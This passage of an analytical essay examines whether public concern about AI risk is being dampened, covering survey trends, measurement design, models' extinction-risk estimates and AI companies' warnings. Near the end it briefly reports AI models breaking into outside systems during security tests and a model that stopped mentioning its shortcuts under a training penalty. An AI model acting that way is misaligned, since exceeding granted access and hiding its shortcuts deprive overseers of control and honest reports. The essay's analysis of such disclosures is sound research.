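In time, there may be no unexposed group left to compare with. If nearly everyone uses the same few assistants, researchers can only compare heavy users with lighter ones. Suppose full exposure to a system lowers concern by 10 points. Comparing fully exposed users with people who have never used it would require about 360 people in each group. If one group gets 80% of full exposure and the other 60%, the gap is only 2 points, and the comparison requires 9,000 people in each group. The lighter users also hear from the heavier ones, which narrows the gap further. Later research can't fix this, so researchers should set up holdout groups and start tracking concern over time before a system spreads. After that, the best remaining options are to switch a feature off for a while in randomly chosen regions, or to compare regions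 that receive an update on different dates.

Hazard data often come from the party that researchers are watching. The water company tests its own wells, and under the Digital Services Act the platforms write their own risk assessments. Scott and Jahangir note that TikTok reported labelling 75.7 million videos as AI-generated in a year, but TikTok didn't make clear whether those were all the AI-generated videos. A count of labels can fall because there are fewer such videos or because TikTok has missed more, so it is a poor measure of how the hazard changes over time. The law requires an outside auditor, who sometimes disagrees with the company. Pornhub argued that checking every visitor's age would push people towards less safe sites, but its auditor rejected the reasoning and found it non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Still, an auditor may be relying on the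 company's figures. The American embassies' air monitors were valuable because they didn't depend on the Chinese authorities. The equivalent in the town would be a laboratory that takes its own samples on days the water company can't predict.

### Which measurements fail independently?

Adding measurements helps only if the same problem doesn't defeat them all. Suppose three tests each miss half of all cases of suppression. If their misses are unrelated, all three will miss one case in eight. Now suppose the tests use data from one company, which has doctored the data in 40% of cases, so that every test misses those. In the remaining cases, each test misses one in six. Each test still misses half of all cases, but all three now miss about 40% of them.

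| Measurement | What would defeat it |
|---|---|
| Hazard readings and experiment logs from the company | The company withholds or alters its records |
| Simulated accounts, matched messages and fixed questions | The company recognises the testers and treats them differently |
| Surveys of people with and without the system | The calm has spread to the comparison group, or the groups differ in some other way |
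| Donated data | The donors aren't the people whom the system treats differently |
| Hazard readings from an independent laboratory | Someone tampers with the samples, or the laboratory tests for the wrong substance |

Measurements in the same row tend to fail together. For example, a company that could spot researchers could fool every part of a study that used simulated accounts, matched messages and fixed questions. A better combination would be an independent laboratory's readings, a doorstep survey of users and non-users, and feeds donated by randomly chosen residents. To hide suppression from all three, a company would have to interfere with a laboratory, a polling firm and the feeds of people it couldn't identify. If all three indicated suppression, it would be worth going to court or to a regulator for the company's records, since only those could show whether it was intentional.

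Agreement between series also guards against false alarms. A researcher who tests 40 series at the usual 5% level will find about two apparent changes even when nothing has happened. If three unrelated series each have a 5% chance of a false alarm in any month, all three will give one in the same month only about once in 8,000 months. But requiring all three to agree would also miss most real cases, because three independent tests that each detect half of them will all detect the same case only one time in eight. It makes more sense to investigate when any one series changes, and to wait for changes in others before accusing anybody.

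Every measurement in the table depends on somebody first thinking of the danger. If nobody suspects the solvent, the laboratory won't test for it, the pollster won't ask about it and the researchers won't know which missing posts to look for. A regulator could reduce this risk by testing a few wells each year for substances picked at random from a long list, including ones that no resident has complained about.

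## Is alarm about AI being dampened now?

Most Americans say they are worried about AI. Repeated surveys show no lasting fall in that worry, so it is unlikely that anyone has calmed the country as a whole. But the surveys can't show how worried people would be if they had seen all the evidence, and one large age group has grown steadily calmer while AI has become more capable.

### What repeated surveys show

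The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 52% were more concerned than excited in June 2026, up from 37% in 2021. However, the 2021 question was worded differently. It referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs" and explained what they do (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026).

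Pew has used the same wording since December 2022, and the share who were more concerned has gone from 38% to 52%, 51%, 50% and 52%. The whole rise happened between December 2022 and August 2023, soon after ChatGPT came out. The share has barely moved in the three years since, although Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*, cites Pew's figures to describe scepticism as "skyrocketing".

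In surveys by Gallup and Bentley University, the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026 (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Worry fell nine points between 2023 and 2025 while AI was advancing quickly, which would have looked suspicious to anyone checking for suppression at the time, but nearly all of it had returned by 2026.

| | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
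|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, more concerned than excited: all adults | 52% | 50% | 52% |
| Pew: ages 18–29 | 42% | 47% | 55% |
| Pew: ages 50–64 | 59% | 52% | 47% |
| Gallup, more harm than good: all adults | 40% | 31% | 39% |
| Gallup: ages 18–29 | 30% | 36% | 47% |

Pew's total has stayed flat since 2023, but concern has risen by 13 points among people under 30 and fallen by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Gallup's figures also suggest that older people became calmer for a time. If people under 30 are a fifth of all adults, the share of people 30 and over who saw more harm than good must have dropped from about 43% to 30% between 2023 and 2025, before rising to 37%. Changes this large are probably not sampling error.

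None of these surveys explains why people in their fifties and early sixties grew calmer. They may have become used to AI or found it useful, or the public warnings of spring 2023 may have raised their worry to a level that could not last. Something in their feeds could also have calmed them. Someone who read only the total would have missed this change.

YouGov, a polling company, asks how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In an early poll of 20,810 adults, 46% were very or somewhat concerned. That share was 37% in March 2025 and 43% that June (YouGov 2025), so this series also fell and then partly recovered. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that since 2023, concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%.

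YouGov's respondents volunteer for its panel, which can distort the results. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared only surveys that had recruited people at random. As an example of the distortion, Roser cites a poll of volunteers in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew asked a random sample the same question, 3% agreed. A distortion that stays the same from one poll to the next would affect a trend less than it affects any single figure.

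All five surveys that Roser compared found more negative than positive views of AI, but the numbers depended heavily on the wording. In both the Pew and Gallup surveys, which offer a middle option, 9% gave the positive answer. When Quinnipiac University asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, 34% said more good and 55% said more harm.

Comparing different questions can therefore create a false trend. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, 30 points above YouGov's June 2025 figure. Some of that gap may be a real increase. But Quinnipiac asked whether AI could "potentially threaten" survival, which is easier to agree with than the claim that AI will end the human race. It also telephoned random numbers instead of using volunteers.

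In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Labow gives no earlier figures for comparison, so this poll is at best a baseline for later ones.

Americans are also unusual in how they feel about AI. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that more people had positive than negative feelings about AI in 34 of the 37 countries where Gallup asked. That isn't a sign of suppression in those countries, since people who feel positive about AI because they expect to gain from it can still think it dangerous.

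### What high concern can rule out

High concern is strong evidence against large-scale, successful suppression but hardly any evidence against a milder kind. Suppose you initially think there is a 20% chance that someone has calmed most of the country. You expect surveys to find high concern 10% of the time if someone has, and 80% of the time if nobody has. Since the surveys do find high concern, your estimate should fall from 20% to 3%.

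A weaker suspicion is that something has lowered concern by only a few points. If so, surveys would still show high concern almost as often as without any dampening, say 78% of the time. By the same calculation, finding high concern would lower your estimate only from 20% to 19.6%.

Pew's question is also a weak measure of alarm because it asks people to weigh concern against excitement. Someone whose concern and excitement have both doubled will give the same answer as before. Pew's flat total could therefore mean that people have not reacted to a growing danger, or that they have noticed both the danger and the benefits growing.

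Comparing two groups that get different information, such as liberals and conservatives, would help show whether alarm is being dampened. Liberals' concern about extinction rose by 19 points. If conservatives' concern would otherwise have risen as much, it is now 20 points lower than it would have been. Conservatives were the natural audience for the right-wing influencers who joined paid campaigns about AI.

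However, this comparison works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, and there is a strong political reason to doubt that. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that President Trump has pushed back against slowing AI development because he fears China would gain an advantage. Conservatives may have followed his lead, or liberals may have become more worried because they don't trust his administration to control AI. Even so, a majority of Republicans (54%) said in the September poll that AI was developing too fast, as did 76% of Democrats.

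### Expecting a catastrophe without being alarmed by it

People can also tell pollsters they are worried about AI without being alarmed, because alarm includes a readiness to act. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June 2026. In that poll, 27% said that AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% of all voters named AI as one of their two most important issues.

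Jain's title gives the share of voters who think extinction is likely but don't rank AI as a top issue, which leaves only about 2% who expect extinction and do rank it. About 7% of the people who expect extinction rank AI as a top issue, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else, so they were barely more likely to treat it as a priority.

Suppression could cause such a gap if people had heard of the danger but never seen the evidence that makes it convincing. But there are more ordinary explanations. Some people give pollsters dramatic answers they don't mean. Others may think no politician could prevent the disaster, or may be more worried about paying their rent.

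In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings about AI would move people to act. They showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk, which includes human extinction. In each of 15 questions, people chose the most and least compelling of four randomly selected messages. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk did worst overall.

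The method measures only how messages compare with one another, so the result does not mean that people feel little fear of extinction. Someone terrified by all six themes still has to put one of them last. The researchers also wanted to know which messages might lead people to sign a petition or contact a representative, and people may find it easier to imagine a law that protects children from chatbots than one that prevents extinction.

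The wording of single messages also mattered. The mental health theme did badly because of one message, about a chatbot that had been a good therapist until it made the user doubt reality. Without that message, the theme would have been about average. Each theme had only three messages, so one or two awkward sentences about extinction could have had a similar effect.

Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the weak response to people's tendencies to avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. These tendencies would make warnings about extinction unpopular even if no feed suppressed them. But the message test did not examine any of the three, so the researchers are applying findings from other subjects. They also want to mobilise the public, which gives them a practical reason to look for messages that work and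 no obvious reason to understate how well extinction warnings work.

Internet search data fit their account. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after prominent public warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when news outlets reported suicides linked to chatbots. The suicides had named victims and grieving parents, whereas nobody has experienced an AI catastrophe.

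Researchers could test whether missing evidence explains the weak response by giving a random half of the participants a plain summary of the case for and against the danger before they rank the messages. If that half ranked warnings about extinction much higher than the other half did, people had probably been missing relevant evidence. If the warnings stayed at the bottom, suppression would be a less likely explanation.

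### What AI models say about the danger

A developer that wanted people to be calm about AI could train its models to play down the risk. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports the answers that 241 models from 33 developers gave on 6 November 2026 when asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". AI researchers had answered the same question in a 2023 survey.

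| | 241 AI models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10.0% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

The typical model gave twice the typical researcher's figure, but the researchers' mean was well above the models' because a minority of researchers gave very high figures. Hardly any model gave a figure that high, so someone who consulted several models could get the impression that experts agree on about 10%.

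Newer models don't give lower figures than older ones, as we would expect if developers had increasingly trained their models to be reassuring. Kauk's best estimate is a very slight rise with release date, though the margin of error allows a fall of at most about 0.7 percentage points a year from a starting point of 10%. More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher figures, with the estimate for a typical model rising from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. In 88% of their answers, models named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause, rather than misuse by people, an answer that would have shifted the blame away from the technology.

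These results are some evidence against crude suppression, but the test was narrow. Kauk used one question in English and reached the models through a programming interface, so the test would miss any instruction to be soothing that a company adds in its own app. Kauk also asked every model on the same day, so the study compares older and newer models that were still available rather than following one product over time.

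The answers are also unlikely to be independent judgments. About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar authorities, and the survey question may have been in their training data. A model that has learned the published answer to a well-known question could still be reassuring in an ordinary conversation. Someone worried about AI is more likely to ask whether her children will be all right than for a probability with a 90% interval. An audit that asked hundreds of everyday questions like hers, in the apps people use, would be a much better test.

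Models do favour AI in other ways. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked 11 models for their top five investments, subjects to study, careers or start-up ideas, without mentioning AI. About 75% of the lists included AI, usually in first place. This alone doesn't establish a bias, because there is no correct number of times to recommend AI, and asking for the "best" or "most promising" options may encourage models to include it.

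In their salary test, which does have correct answers, the researchers asked the models to estimate the pay for 2,004 real American jobs, half of them in AI. On average, the models overestimated pay by 11.0% for AI jobs and by 3.5% for closely matched jobs outside AI. When the researchers changed only the job title, from an ordinary one to an AI one, the estimates rose by about 10%. In the matched pairs, the AI jobs actually paid only 2.7% more.

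Trabelsi and colleagues did not ask models about danger, so their results don't show that models understate it. A model can overrate AI careers and still put the chance of catastrophe at 10%. The researchers suggest that the bias may come from training text that associates AI with growth and innovation, in which case it could have arisen without any developer intending it. The bias could still reduce alarm indirectly. A student who asks for career advice and is repeatedly told that AI is the best choice may come to see it mainly as an opportunity, even though none of the advice was about its risks.

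### Do AI companies warn too much or too little?

Tobacco companies denied the danger of their product, but some leaders of AI companies say that theirs could kill everyone. People disagree about why.

Kayser-Bril argues that these warnings help companies avoid regulation of present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. The best evidence for this view comes from 2023. In March, some technology executives, including Elon Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, but according to Kayser-Bril none of them stopped developing their own. In May, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic signed a statement about the risk of extinction from AI. In September, the president of the European Commission repeated its words, then praised voluntary rules designed by AI companies. A few months later, she pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act.

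This sequence is suggestive, but it doesn't show that the warnings caused the weakening. Breaking with the moratorium doesn't prove bad faith either, because an executive can sincerely want everyone to stop and still refuse to stop alone. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim to have found a secret plan and thinks the executives more likely saw how well the message worked and kept using it.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the people giving these warnings believed them before they had anything to sell. Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic, was debating the risk from superintelligent AI in 2013, before Anthropic or OpenAI existed and before he worked in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said publicly that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped they would cooperate.

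Alexander also points to people who gain nothing from the industry's success or have given up money to speak out. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning, left Google to warn about AI. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him about $2 million. People who resign in protest are not representative of AI workers, but a corporate sales strategy would not explain why they gave up so much.

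Alexander's evidence makes it hard to believe that the danger is simply a marketing invention. It is weaker evidence against the claim that companies benefit from warnings their leaders sincerely believe. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes that claim and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering enormous stock market flotations. Warning that a product could end civilisation also makes it sound capable of routine office work. Tobacco companies likewise benefited from promoting honest research on asbestos.

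Warnings about extinction don't seem to be distracting the public from present harms, since worry about those harms has grown. The share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026 in Pew's surveys, and from 73% to 79% in one year in Gallup's. Quinnipiac's poll found that people worry more about others using AI to cause harm than about AI itself threatening humanity. Kayser-Bril's argument is mainly about politicians, though, and these surveys don't show what has distracted them.

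Companies now also have reasons to warn less. Tangermann blames "fearmongering" for some of the industry's unpopularity, which could persuade a chief executive to sound more cheerful. Political pressure could have the same effect. Ortutay and Sanders report that even the leaders of companies building the most advanced models want to slow down so that regulation can catch up, while Trump opposes slowing down. His opposition to a slowdown doesn't show that officials have told anyone to stop describing the danger, but a company that depends on the government's goodwill may decide to keep quiet without being asked.

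To test this, researchers could count the warnings in executives' speeches and company reports before and after a change in political pressure. They would also need to include the companies' advertisements, which probably reach many more people than a chief executive's essays. Serazio studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. So an AI company can warn politicians about a catastrophe while advertising a helpful assistant to the public, and each audience may hear mostly one side.

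### Who counts the incidents?

Researchers can't tell whether concern about AI has kept up with the danger unless they can measure the danger, and for that they depend heavily on what developers disclose. In 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. Google disclosed the training run in which a penalty led a model to stop mentioning its shortcuts. Such disclosures are valuable, but their number is a poor measure of how many incidents occur.

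Suppose AI systems cause 20 serious incidents one year and 40 the next, and the share that developers publish falls from half to a fifth. The published number drops from 10 to 8 while the real number doubles. The published number can also rise when models behave no worse, because a company that improves its monitoring will find more incidents. Developers that publish a lot can look more dangerous than rivals that publish nothing, which gives them a reason to publish less.

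Researchers could use reports from outside the companies to help estimate how many incidents are missing, with much the same method ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose developers publish 12 incidents in a year, outside investigators find 10, and 4 are on both lists. The developers published 40% of the incidents outsiders found. If they published the same share of all incidents, the total would be 12 ÷ 0.4, or 30.

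The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other. But a company has the most reason to publish an incident when outsiders already know about it. If eight of the outsiders' 10 incidents were also on the company's list for that reason, the estimate would fall to 12 ÷ 0.8, or 15. Incidents that never leave a company's own computers are even harder to count, because outsiders may have no chance of finding them.

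Even a complete count wouldn't measure the chance of extinction, which has never happened. The usual substitute is to ask experts. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave a median estimate of 5%. Alexander cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers in which more than half put the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. If the two surveys asked the same question, the median at least doubled in a year, while public concern in Pew's surveys stayed flat. But such surveys often ask about the risk in several ways, so the difference could come from the wording. Experts also depend on what developers disclose about their newest models, so their estimates aren't a fully independent check on the public's information.
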